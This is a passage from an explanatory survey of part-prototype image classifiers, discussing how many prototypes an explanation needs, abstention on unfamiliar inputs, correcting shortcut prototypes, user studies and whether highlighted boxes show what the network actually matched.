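For the first image, the emperor penguin scores 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the royal penguin scores 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network predicts a royal penguin. An explanation limited to the top prototype shows the royal beak with a similarity of 8, which looks like a good reason for the prediction.

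For the second image, the emperor penguin scores 60 + 70 + 7 = 137 and the royal penguin still scores 115, so the prediction changes to emperor. The top prototype is still the royal beak, with the same similarity of 8. The same explanation fits two images with different predictions, so it can't be enough to justify either prediction.

Adding the remaining evidence for the royal penguin wouldn't help, because the last three rows of the table are identical for both images and account for all 115 points. The images differ only in the evidence for the emperor penguin, which an explanation of the answer "royal penguin" might well leave out.

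This seems to contradict Nauta and Seifert, who argue that part-prototype explanations cover the model's output by design and that a different classification comes with a different explanation. Their argument holds for the complete score sheet, which differs between the two penguins. But for ProtoPNet on 200 bird species, the complete sheet has 2,000 prototypes.

### Explanations that guarantee the prediction

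Soria and colleagues want an explanation that is short but sufficient. They start from the abductive explanation, an idea from formal logic. It is a set of facts about an input such that every input with the same facts gets the same output. For images, the facts are usually the values of certain pixels, which mean little to a person. An abductive latent explanation instead uses facts about the embedding, namely how similar certain patches are to certain prototypes.

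Let $v$ be the input, $c$ the predicted class and $E$ the set of similarities in the explanation. $E$ is sufficient if

$$\text{for every input } x:\quad \phi_E(h(x), h(v)) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x) = c,$$

where $\phi_E$ means that the embedding of $x$ agrees with that of $v$ on everything $E$ specifies. The explanation is minimal if removing any entry would lose the guarantee.

To check a candidate explanation, the method finds the lowest and highest similarity that each unlisted prototype could have. For each rival class, it then sets every unlisted similarity to whichever limit favours the rival more. If the predicted class still beats every rival, the explanation is sufficient.

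The simplest way to limit the similarities of unlisted prototypes is to list prototypes in descending order of similarity, so that no unlisted prototype can exceed the last one listed. In the first penguin image, if only the royal beak is listed, the other similarities could be anything from 0 to 8. In the worst case, the emperor penguin scores 216 and the royal penguin 120. The next prototype is the emperor's neck patch, with a similarity of 3, so the remaining three can be at most 3. The worst case is now 81 for the emperor and 95 for the royal penguin, so two prototypes are enough to guarantee the royal penguin prediction. The second prototype is evidence for the losing class, but listing it helps because its low similarity shows how weak that evidence is.

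Distances can give tighter limits. If a patch is close to one prototype, it can't also be close to a second prototype that is far from the first. The triangle inequality makes this exact:

$$|d(z,p_j) - d(p_j,p_i)| \;\le\; d(z,p_i) \;\le\; d(z,p_j) + d(p_j,p_i).$$

Suppose a patch $z$ is 1 unit from the royal beak prototype, which is 5 units from the emperor beak prototype. The patch must then be between 4 and 6 units from the emperor beak, so its similarity to the emperor beak under ProtoPNet's formula is between 0.03 and 0.06. The explanation doesn't need to list this comparison, because the patch's distance from the royal beak already rules out a strong match with the emperor beak.

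Knowing a patch's distance to a second prototype further narrows the range of its possible distances to a third. If two prototypes are 6 units apart and a patch is 5 units from each, the patch is 4 units from the midpoint between them. If a third prototype is 10 units from that midpoint and equally far from the first two, the patch is between 6 and 14 units from it, whereas the triangle inequality alone would give 5.4 to 15.4. Soria and colleagues repeat this step with each new distance, and the region that could contain the patch never grows.

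The algorithm adds comparisons until the guarantee holds, then removes any that the guarantee doesn't need. It doesn't use the slow automated provers that pixel-based versions rely on, but it has to set limits for every patch of the image, since any patch could be the best match for an unlisted prototype.

### How many comparisons real networks need

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table shows the average number of prototypes needed to guarantee a prediction when the method lists them in descending order.

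| Images | Accuracy | All predictions | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98% | 8.8 | 8.8 | none in the sample |
| Car models | 90% | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 everyday classes) | 83% | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 82% | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Bird species | 84% | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Flowers | 72% | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
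| CIFAR-100 (100 everyday classes) | 62% | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

Only the digits needed fewer than ten on average. On CIFAR-100, the list included nearly all of the roughly 1,000 prototypes.

The triangle inequality shortened the explanations for CIFAR-10, where each image has a single patch, to 8.7 comparisons between a patch and a prototype. It was much less useful to a reader for the bird images, which have 49 patches each. Correct predictions needed 671 comparisons, and wrong ones needed all 98,000 possible comparisons. The method based on two or more distances exceeded a two-day limit on some of the larger images.

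Soria and colleagues conclude that humans arguably can't read explanations of this size, and they see this as a finding about prototype networks rather than a fault in their method. They also say that nearly all of the original ProtoPNet explanations for these models are misleading. The averages don't quite establish that, because a few very long explanations can raise an average a lot. Correct car predictions averaged 12.3, but many of them may have needed fewer than ten.

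The guarantee may also be stricter than a reader needs, because it covers every combination of similarities within the limits, including ones that no real photograph would produce. Some of the explanation's length may therefore protect against impossible cases. Even so, a reader who sees ten prototypes cannot tell whether ten were enough for that photograph.

Wrong predictions needed longer explanations than correct ones in every collection whose sample included wrong predictions, so Soria and colleagues suggest using explanation length as a sign of uncertainty. A likely reason is that the two highest class scores tend to be close when a prediction is wrong, so guaranteeing the prediction takes more evidence. If so, the gap between those scores might give much the same warning with far less computation.

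The length also depends on the type of network. *Beyond $L_2$* extends the method to networks with other similarity measures, including TesNet, which uses cosine similarity. These are the shortest explanations it found for four networks on the bird photographs:

| Network | Accuracy | Average number of prototypes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 | 218 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 | 44 |
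| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 | 156 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 | 38 |

For TesNet and PIP-Net, the standard deviation of explanation length is more than twice the average, so most explanations are probably shorter than the average and a few are very long.

*Beyond $L_2$* attributes PIP-Net's short explanations to its class weights, which are never negative and mostly zero. Suppose the prototypes for the predicted class give it exactly 2.5 points, and a rival class has two prototypes with weights of 2 and 1.5. No prototype in PIP-Net can score above 1, so the rival could get at most 3.5 points, which would be enough to win. If the explanation also includes the first rival prototype's score of 0.1, the rival's maximum falls to 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7, so it can't win. On cat and dog breeds, PIP-Net's explanations needed 30 prototypes on average, compared with 99 for ProtoPNet.

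### How many prototypes to show

The size of an explanation depends on what one counts. Nauta and colleagues count 2,000 prototypes in ProtoPNet's explanation of one bird, while *ProtoSolo* (Peng, He and Chen, 2025) counts ten. Ten prototypes belong to the predicted species, but all 2,000 affect which species the model predicts. If one counts only prototypes that score above 0.1, PIP-Net's best version uses about four for the predicted species and ten across all species.

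A single patch is often hard to interpret, so PIP-Net illustrates each prototype with several. *Personalized Interpretability* describes a display with ten patches per prototype, so an explanation with four prototypes would show 40 pictures for one bird. That display also leaves out prototypes whose class weight is below a threshold, so the prototypes shown may not account for the full score.

Another option is to build a network that uses fewer prototypes. In ProtoSolo, only the best-matching prototype of each class counts. Peng and colleagues give the example of a Laysan albatross whose best match has a similarity of 4.99 and adds 15.89 points to the species' score. The best match for the western gull has a similarity of 1.92 and adds 5.11 points. One prototype therefore explains practically all of a species' score, but it doesn't rule out the other 199 species. Knowing that none of them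 had a closer match wouldn't rule them out either, because the weights differ between species. They are about 3.2 for the albatross and 2.7 for the gull, and a species with a larger weight could score higher with a weaker match.

ProtoSolo was less accurate than ProtoPNet on birds (74.9% against 79.2%) but more accurate on cars (89.5% against 86.1%). However, ProtoSolo skips projection, and ProtoPNet reached 89.9% on cars when Peng and colleagues trained it without projection too. Using one prototype per class therefore lowered accuracy slightly on cars and by about five points on birds. *COMIX* (2025), which explains images by features they share with their nearest neighbours among the training images, also reports a trade-off between performance and short explanations.

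A shortened explanation may be easier to read, but people may still be unable to work out the model's prediction from it. Nauta and Seifert describe a study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, who showed participants only the last two prototypes on a ProtoTree path to reduce the participants' workload. Participants identified the model's prediction from the explanation 43% of the time when the model was right and 33% when it was wrong. The study didn't test complete paths, so shortening them may not have caused the low scores. Participants who saw Grad-CAM heat maps did only slightly better, at 48% and 36%.

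### Whether to show evidence for other classes

The penguin example is a strong argument for showing evidence for at least one rival class. This is easy with two classes. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) includes a PIP-Net explanation with the top three prototypes each for "malignant" and "benign". A doctor can then see whether the benign evidence was weak or almost as strong as the malignant evidence.

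With 200 classes, the designer has to choose which rivals to include. The class with the second-highest score is the natural choice, because it came closest to winning. Printing both totals, such as 115 and 47 for the first penguin, would show which class won and by how much, but not why the rival scored lower.

A designer could also state an upper limit on the scores of the prototypes left out of the explanation. For the first penguin, the explanation could show the royal beak at 8 and the emperor neck patch at 3, and add that no other prototype scored above 3. A reader who also had the weights could use these scores and the limit to check the prediction. In a network that needs 200 prototypes to guarantee a prediction, a similar note would be true but wouldn't rule out a different prediction.

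### When an input resembles no prototype

A photograph of a car would match none of the penguin prototypes well, but a network that has to choose a class would still call it a penguin. The usual way of turning scores into probabilities can hide the problem. ProtoPNet uses the softmax function,

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where $s_k$ is the score for class $k$. The result depends only on the differences between scores. With two classes, scores of 23 and 20 give probabilities of 95% and 5%, and so do scores of 3 and 0. The second input may resemble almost nothing the network has learned, but a reader who sees only the 95% would not know.

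Nauta and Seifert expect most part-prototype models to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs for this reason, and they suggest that the raw scores might be a better guide. They see a bigger problem with ProtoTree. An image that contains none of the prototypes on its path takes the "absent" branch every time, so all such images reach the same leaf, which still assigns them a class. As one quick fix, they propose making the model abstain at that leaf.

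PIP-Net shows the raw scores and can abstain when they are all close to zero. Nauta and colleagues tested this on a version trained to recognise cat and dog breeds. They set a minimum score for each breed so that the network accepted 95% of ordinary pet photographs. With those minimum scores, it also accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. A version trained on birds accepted 8.1% of the pets.

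For the rejected images, a designer could leave out the probabilities, state that no prototype matched well, and pass the case to a person. However, the limits also cause the network to reject 5% of the pets it should recognise. Telling cars from cats is easier than the task a hospital would face. A scan of a rare disease may contain many of the same parts as a scan of a common one, and those parts could raise the rare scan's score well above the minimum.

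## Prototypes as a description of the whole model

A ProtoPNet applies the same prototypes and class weights to every photograph, so a designer can list them once as a global explanation. For each species, the list shows which prototypes raise its score and how heavily each one is weighted. A reader could learn before seeing any prediction that the network recognises cardinals by the head and wing and has no prototype for the tail.

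The list leaves out the embedding, which determines how close a photograph is to each prototype. Two networks with identical lists but different embeddings would classify some photographs differently.

### Summarising the data and summarising the model

People claim that a set of prototypes shows what the data are like and how the model works, but a set can do one without the other. Karolczak (2025) combines the two claims in slides, describing prototypes as summaries of the classes that help people grasp "what each class looks like to the model".

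Suppose that, of the seven invented patients, the three who stayed well were all in ward A and the four who deteriorated were all in ward B. A model that ignores age and predicts deterioration for everyone in ward B classifies all seven correctly. The patients aged 41 and 61 are still the best pair for summarising the ages, with an MMD-critic score of 0.35. But a doctor who saw these two records would probably conclude that the model bases its predictions on age. The doctor would then expect the model to predict that a 41-year-old in ward B would stay well, but it would predict deterioration.

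The patients aged 41 and 80 summarise the ages badly, with a score of only 0.07, but they reproduce the model perfectly if distance depends only on the ward. Each new patient then matches the prototype from the same ward and gets that prototype's outcome. The doctor would have to know how the model measures distance, because the two records alone still suggest that it uses age. Adding criticisms wouldn't help, because they show which patients the prototypes represent badly, not where the prototypes misdescribe the model.

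The second claim has better support for a ProtoPNet, whose prototypes are part of the calculation, than for prototypes chosen from the data without using the model. The first claim is weaker because Chen and colleagues designed the training to favour parts characteristic of one species but not others, so a feature all birds share may have no prototype, however common it is in the photographs.

### Reading a prototype through its nearest patches

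Projection ties each prototype to one training patch, but a single patch can be ambiguous. A patch showing a red head could stand for the colour, the shape or the sky behind it. Chen and colleagues therefore search all the photographs for the patches most similar to the prototype. The patches for one prototype were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those for another were yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. If the patches most similar to a red head also included brown heads of the same shape, the prototype would be unlikely to stand for the colour.

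The lists also expose faults:

- Two prototypes with nearly the same list are duplicates.
- A list of sky or branches from photographs of many species points to a background prototype.
- A list that shows the same irrelevant object in photographs of one species points to a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task.

In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues added coloured squares to training photographs to create shortcuts. The four best matches for one prototype all centred on the orange square that marked rhinoceros auklets. Many prototypes are harder to interpret. In a user study for *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), people did not consider many of the learned prototypes useful for understanding.

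### Looking for biological patterns with ProteinPNet

Prototypes can also help people learn about the data, if the network has learned real patterns in it. In *ProteinPNet*, McConnell, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a part-prototype network to distinguish two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. They used 1,021 tissue images, each recording 43 proteins, which they compressed into three channels. The network classified 80.7% of images correctly, compared with 60.5% for always guessing adenocarcinoma.

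To interpret a prototype, the researchers took the 100 images that matched it most strongly, isolated the best-matching fifth of each, and measured how the cells in these regions were arranged. The squamous regions were densely connected clumps with few other cells among the tumour cells. The adenocarcinoma regions looked like glands, and more immune and connective-tissue cells had entered the tumour. Both descriptions agree with existing knowledge of these cancers, so the method can recover real patterns. An unexpected pattern would need separate confirmation.

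McConnell and colleagues replaced the learned prototypes with random patches but kept the trained embedding, and accuracy fell by only 6.2 points. The original network had beaten guessing by 20 points, and the version with random patches still beat it by about 14. McConnell and colleagues reasonably take the fall as evidence that the learned prototypes carry useful information, but most of the accuracy above guessing seems to come from the embedding, and the prototypes don't show how.

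The other result comes from artificial images in two classes, each with a different planted pattern. In one run, a prototype matched blank space, because the network recognised one class by its pattern and the other by the absence of that pattern. The prototypes described the model correctly, but a biologist who took them as a summary of the data would have missed one of the two patterns.

### Pruning, coverage and accuracy

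Pruning removes prototypes from a trained network. Chen and colleagues automate part of it by removing prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of species, since such prototypes usually match the background. This rule would probably keep the orange-square prototype, because only auklets had orange squares. Someone has to look at the pictures to catch shortcuts like this.

A shorter list is easier to read but may leave some inputs without a good match. In the earlier example, the two cardinal prototypes, say a head and a wing, contribute 4.6 and 2.4 points, and the jay gets 1.4. Without the wing prototype, the cardinal still wins by 4.6 to 1.4. In another photograph, leaves hide the cardinal's head, so the head prototype contributes only 0.7 points. The cardinal wins by 3.1 to 1.4 with both prototypes but loses by 0.7 to 1.4 without the wing prototype. If few photographs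 hide the head, removing the wing prototype will hardly change average accuracy, even though the set no longer covers those photographs.

Changing the remaining weights can compensate for a missing prototype. With a weight of 2.5 on the head, the half-hidden cardinal scores 1.75 and is again classified correctly. The higher weight also raises the cardinal score of any other bird with a similar head, so it may cause new errors.

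Adding prototypes doesn't always improve performance. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) varied the number of prototypes in agents, programs that learn through trial and error which actions earn the most reward. As the number of prototypes increased, the reward rose and then levelled off for a simulated walking robot, but rose and then fell in the video game Pong. They attribute the fall to noise, because the Pong agent has to compute its embedding from raw pixels, whereas the robot's inputs are physical quantities such as position and speed.

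### From the whole model to one prediction

The score sheet for one photograph combines the prototypes and weights from the global list with that photograph's similarity scores. The woodpecker head prototype has a weight of 1.180 for every photograph, and only its similarity score changes. A reader who has studied the list can apply that knowledge to each score sheet, for example by discounting a background prototype wherever it appears. This is harder with shortened score sheets, because they may omit prototypes that the prediction depended on.

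Global feature importance is usually an average of local explanations. An analyst computes the SHAP values for many patients and averages their absolute values. Suppose a drug raises the predicted risk by two points for half of the patients and lowers it by two points for the other half. The average absolute value is 2, and the average with signs is 0. A doctor can't tell from either number whether the drug will raise or lower the next patient's predicted risk, and the 0 doesn't match any patient's own explanation.

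The prototype list needs no averaging, but it doesn't show how often each prototype matters. A prototype with a large weight may match hardly any photographs. To find out how often a prototype matters, an analyst has to average its contribution over many inputs, and that average can hide differences between groups, just as an average SHAP value can.

### Correcting a model through its prototypes

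If a prototype shows a shortcut, a person can try to remove it without knowing how to program the network. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, introduced a method for this called ProtoPDebug. It works in rounds:

1. The person looks at the training images that match each prototype best, five per prototype for birds and ten for X-rays.
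2. If a match looks like a shortcut, the person marks it, and the software adds the embedding of the matching region to a forbidden set. The person can also mark good matches for the network to keep.
3. The network trains again, with a penalty for matching forbidden regions and another for failing to match the good ones.
4. The rounds continue until the person finds no more shortcuts.

The penalty for forbidden regions is

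$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y=1}^{v}\;\max_{p \in P_y,\; f \in F_y} s(p,f),$$

where $v$ is the number of classes, $P_y$ contains the prototypes of class $y$, $F_y$ contains its forbidden regions and $s$ is the similarity score. Only the strongest forbidden match in each class counts, so training pushes the worst prototype away first.

One mark can correct many images, because a coloured square is irrelevant wherever it appears. An older method, IAIA-BL, requires people to outline the relevant pixels in each image. Bontempelli and colleagues compared the two on five bird species, three of which had coloured squares in their training photographs. With one marked example per square, ProtoPDebug did as well as a network trained on clean photographs. IAIA-BL did worse, even with outlines for every training image.

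They also tested five species for which ordinary networks relied on natural backgrounds. The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62, although it fell slightly for one species. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most members of a class and raises few false alarms. The share of the prototypes' response that fell on relevant pixels rose from 0.68 to 0.88, which shows more directly that the network relied less on shortcuts. Corrections could also bring out new shortcuts. After the user rejected tree branches for one species, the network began relying on a chain instead.

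On chest X-rays, where networks had learned to detect COVID-19 partly from text and other marks on the image, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54. The test X-rays came from different collections than the training ones, so the corrected model probably scored higher because it relied less on shortcuts. It still performed poorly. If F1 was calculated for the COVID-positive class, labelling all 1,744 test X-rays positive would have scored 0.51.

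ProtoPDebug has to retrain the network after each round, and the result is hard to predict. Donnelly and colleagues avoid this with a Rashomon set, a collection of models that perform about equally well on the same data. They fix the embedding and the prototypes and vary only the class weights $w$. Near the best weights $w^*$, the training loss is approximately

$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^{\top}H(w-w^*),$$

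where the matrix $H$ describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights change. All weights that keep the loss below a chosen limit belong to the set. To remove a prototype, the software sets its weight to zero and looks for other weights that stay within the limit.

Suppose two prototypes each have a weight of 1 and the limit allows the loss to rise by 0.25. If their similarity scores tend to rise and fall together, $H$ might have 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Setting the first weight to zero raises the loss by 0.5. Raising the second weight to 1.9 at the same time reduces the increase to 0.095, so the software can remove the first prototype. If the prototypes provide unrelated evidence, the off-diagonal entries are 0 instead. Changing the second weight then can't bring the increase below 0.5, and the software reports that it can't remove the prototype. In one of the real networks,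 removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another.

Donnelly and colleagues recruited 31 people online to correct a bird-classification network trained on photographs that had coloured squares for 100 of the 200 species. Participants removed 81 prototypes on average and took about 34 minutes. The researchers then applied the same removals with other methods.

| Method | Computing time, minutes | Change in accuracy, points | Standard deviation |
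|---|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 | 2.9 |
| Set the weights to zero, then retrain the last layer | 8.4 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 | 10.4 |
| Rashomon set | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.7 |

The Rashomon set was fast and kept accuracy almost unchanged. ProtoPDebug did slightly better on average but sometimes produced much worse models. Retraining the last layer also preserved accuracy, but in separate tests it often gave "removed" prototypes some of their weight back.

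Prototypes removed from the Rashomon set contribute nothing to the prediction. But the network may still use the squares, because the embedding hasn't changed and each patch embedding depends partly on pixels outside the patch. To check, one could classify the same photographs with and without the squares and count how many predictions change.

The same researchers pruned a network for skin lesions from 21 prototypes to 12, removing those that missed the lesion or repeated another prototype. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software blocked the removal of one more prototype that looked like a shortcut, and when the researchers forced it, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

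Donnelly and colleagues conclude that the refusal was correct. It did prevent a large loss of accuracy, but the software evaluates models on the training data, so it would also keep a shortcut that predicts the labels well there. Test images from the same collection can contain the same shortcut, so images from another hospital would be a better test of whether the prototype captured something about the disease.

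### Predicting what a model will do

A good description of a model should help people predict its outputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether five kinds of explanation did this for 32 students. The students saw small neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative and people as having high or low incomes. One kind of explanation came from a network with learned prototypes, each standing for a whole review or record. The network gave each input the class of its most similar prototype. The explanation showed that prototype and up to six words or features that contributed to the match.

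In one test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the other test, students saw an input, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the edited version before and after seeing an explanation of the original prediction. The model was wrong on half of the original inputs, so students couldn't succeed just by knowing the right answers.

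Prototypes raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points, from a baseline of about 63%. On new inputs, accuracy fell by 2.6 points, well within the margin of error. LIME improved predictions on the income data by 11.3 points with both tests combined. The two gains were the only statistically significant results among 20 overlapping comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. There was also no evidence that explanations students rated higher helped them more.

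The result for edited inputs supports prototypes as local explanations, since students had the explanation in front of them. The test with new inputs comes closer to testing a global explanation, and prototypes didn't help there. But students saw only the prototypes that matched the 16 examples, not the full set of up to 40 per class, and had to remember them, which some reported was difficult.

Later studies used agents with far fewer prototypes, few enough for people to keep track of. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) introduced PW-Net, which turns a trained agent into a prototype model. A person chooses typical situations for each action, such as a left-hand bend for steering left, and sets the weights by hand. PW-Net then learns to compare the current situation with these prototypes so that it reproduces the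 original agent's actions. In a user study, people performed the task better with PW-Net than with standard explanations or none, and their trust matched the agent's reliability more closely.

Because people pick PW-Net's prototypes, its global explanation is easy to understand from the start. Learned prototypes were harder to get working. *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions* reports that PW-Net earned a reward of 219 in a car-racing game, but a version that learned its prototypes and weights earned only 112. The paper's own method, which lets actions share learned prototypes, also earned 219. The agent in *This State Looks Like That* computes its actions as a similarity-weighted mixture over learned prototypes and performs as well as the standard agent.

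Vamshi and Yang also automated the choice of prototypes. They trained a small network to group situations in which the agent takes the same action, learned one central point per action, and used the recorded situation nearest to that point as the prototype. They tested whether these prototypes helped people anticipate the car-racing agent's mistakes. Twenty-five people saw the prototypes, while another 25 were told only that the car had learned from millions of simulations to finish the track as fast as possible.

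Everyone judged how safely the car would drive in 20 scenes, on a five-point scale. Ten scenes came from the ordinary game, and the agent drove safely in all of them. The other ten had new types of road and red obstacles, and the agent failed. The groups gave similar ratings in the familiar scenes. In the unfamiliar ones, people who had seen the prototypes were more likely to expect unsafe driving, while the other group tended to overestimate safety.

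This is some evidence that prototypes help people notice when an agent is outside its experience. But Vamshi and Yang plot the ratings without a significance test, so it is hard to judge how reliable the difference is. The agent also failed in every unfamiliar scene, so participants could do well by distrusting the car whenever the road looked different from the prototypes, without understanding how it chose its actions. A few random frames from the ordinary game might have worked just as well, but no group in the study saw them. Including unfamiliar scenes that the agent handled safely would have shown whether people could tell which changes affected its driving.

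## Whether people and the model see the same resemblance

A ProtoPNet explanation shows a boxed patch of the photograph next to a prototype, and viewers naturally assume that they can see the resemblance that raised the score. That assumption depends on three conditions:

- The box surrounds the pixels that produced the match.
- The network treats patches as similar when a person would.
- A prototype stands for the same thing in every photograph, so that what a viewer learns from one explanation applies to the next.

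An explanation can meet one condition and fail another. A box might correctly surround a bird's red head while the network matched the head by a texture that nobody would notice. Researchers have tested the three conditions on learned part-prototypes in image networks, so their results don't directly apply to retrieved similar cases.

### How a box can end up in the wrong place

ProtoPNet draws a box by stretching a prototype's 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores over the photograph and marking the top 5% of values. In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, that is about 2,500 pixels, the area of a square 50 pixels wide. ProtoTree sets every cell except the best match to zero before stretching the grid.

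Stretching the grid matches each cell to the square of the photograph directly beneath it, but a cell can depend on a much larger area, called its receptive field. A filter three pixels wide mixes each pixel with its neighbours, so the receptive field is 3 pixels wide after one layer, 5 after two and 21 after ten. It grows faster once the network starts shrinking the grid, and in a deep network it can cover the whole photograph. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* that ProtoPNet's code computes the receptive field's size but never uses it.

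They checked whether the stretched maps were right by blacking out the pixels that each map ranked highest, which should make the similarity score fall sharply if the map is right. For each match, they did this in small steps, up to 2% of the photograph, and recorded how much of the score remained.

They ran the same test on two methods that trace the score back through the network. SmoothGrads measures how strongly the score responds to each pixel and averages the result over several slightly noisy copies of the photograph. Prototype relevance propagation (PRP), which Gautam and colleagues developed for ProtoPNet, divides the score among the inputs of each layer in turn until every pixel has a share. A shorter version of the study, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), adds a random map as a baseline. The table shows the average share of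 the score that remained when the researchers deleted pixels from the prototypes' own training photographs (lower is better).

| Network and images | Stretched map | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 39% | 37% | 31% | 77% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 46% | 34% | 31% | 60% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 98% | 91% | 78% | 99% |
| ProtoTree, cars | 96% | 88% | 75% | 99% |

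ProtoTree's stretched maps were hardly better than random ones. ProtoPNet's did much better on the prototypes, but less well on new photographs. For cars, 88% of the score remained with the stretched map, 68% with PRP and 94% with the random map.

Even PRP left most of ProtoTree's score intact, probably because ProtoTree's prototypes depend on larger areas. The researchers had to delete about 7% of the photograph before the score fell below a fifth of its original value, compared with less than 2% for ProtoPNet on the same type of network.

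A misplaced box can make a sound model look biased. With stretched maps, 35.4% of the prototypes in a ProtoTree trained on birds seemed to show background, as did 51.9% of the matching patches in test photographs. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5%, which is only one prototype. Correcting a model by removing its apparent background prototypes could therefore delete many useful ones. The green leaf that seemed to separate catbirds from terns in an earlier ProtoTree is also worth rechecking with a better map. Gautam and colleagues found that stretched maps sometimes hide a real shortcut too, such as a watermark that appears mostly in photographs of one class.

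Xu-Darme and colleagues expect the same problem in ProtoPool, Deformable ProtoPNet and the cosine-similarity variant TesNet, because all three reuse ProtoPNet's drawing code. PRP is a reasonable replacement, but it is a post-hoc explanation. A ProtoPNet computes its predictions from similarity scores, but the box a viewer sees comes from a separate calculation that can be wrong.

### Changing the photograph outside the box

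Even a well-placed box doesn't show that the rest of the photograph was irrelevant. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, define spatial misalignment as the largest change in a prototype's similarity that someone can cause by altering only pixels outside the highlighted region:

$$\Delta = \max_{\bar{x}}\,\lVert s(p, x) - s(p, \bar{x})\rVert,$$

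where $s(p,x)$ is the grid of similarity scores between prototype $p$ and photograph $x$, and $\bar{x}$ is any version of $x$ with the highlighted region left intact. If $\Delta$ is zero, the highlighted region contains everything that mattered for the match.

Sacha and colleagues could not try every possible alteration, so they searched for a damaging one. For each bird photograph, they took the prototype with the strongest match and drew a box around the top 10% of its map. They then adjusted the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps, each chosen to lower the prototype's score. The last column of the table gives the result after the best remedy they tried.

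| Network | Fall in similarity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in similarity with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% | 1.7% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% | 8.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% | 1.7% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% | 0.1% |

In the earlier woodpecker example, the bird's head contributed 7.67 points to the species' score. If the head's similarity fell by 23.7%, it would contribute only 5.85 points, even though the pixels in the box had not changed. ProtoTree lost the most accuracy despite a modest fall in similarity, perhaps because a small change in similarity can send a photograph down the other branch of the tree.

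These figures come from deliberate interference, and an ordinary change of background would probably do less harm. But they show that the network's scores depend on pixels that the explanation leaves out.

Sacha and colleagues attribute TesNet's stability mainly to its similarity measure, because the network stayed stable when they removed its special training losses. ProtoPNet's similarity score drops steeply near a perfect match, which may make it easier to disturb. Cosine similarity also gave better accuracy in the ProtoPNeXt experiments, so designers have two reasons to prefer it.

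Both remedies change how the network trains. One passes each photograph through the network a second time with everything outside the highlighted region hidden, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. This makes training about 40% longer. The other covers random rectangles of the training photographs with grey or noise, which adds almost no training time. For ProtoPNet, the rectangles alone reduced the fall in similarity to 5.0% and raised ordinary accuracy from 76.4% to 78.6%. Using both remedies reduced the fall to 1.7%, with ordinary accuracy at 76.5%. The remedies helped ProtoPool much less.

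### Cutting the photograph into pieces first

A stricter solution is to give the network only the patch. In *ProtoMask*, Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025) use an existing segmentation model to divide each photograph into regions. They crop the photograph around each region, enlarge the crops and pass them through the network one at a time, so a crop's embedding can't contain information from the rest of the photograph. With SAM2, the better of the two segmentation models they tried, each bird photograph produced 11 crops.

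Meinert and colleagues trained ProtoMask and three older designs with a common procedure that wasn't tuned for each one, so all the accuracies are lower than in the original papers. ProtoMask with SAM2 classified 73.0% of birds correctly, compared with 68.6% for ProtoPNet and 74.4% for PIP-Net. It was the most accurate of the four on dogs and the least accurate on cars. The older designs had an advantage because they received photographs already cropped to the bird, dog or car.

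ProtoMask's prototypes were less satisfactory. On birds, its highlighted areas covered 42.6% of the animal on average, compared with 10.1% for ProtoPNet. High coverage suggests that the network is using the bird, but it also means that many prototypes represent most of the bird rather than a part. Only 6.1% of ProtoMask's prototypes consistently matched the same body part, compared with 47.1% for ProtoPNet and 48.3% for PIP-Net.

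The segmentation model seems to be the cause. It might outline a head in one photograph and a whole bird in the next, and in a preliminary check only about 9% of its regions recurred across photographs of the same species. So although ProtoMask guarantees that a match depends only on the displayed crop, a viewer can't rely on its prototypes to keep the same meaning. A segmentation model that found the same parts every time might fix this.

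### Invisible changes that move a match

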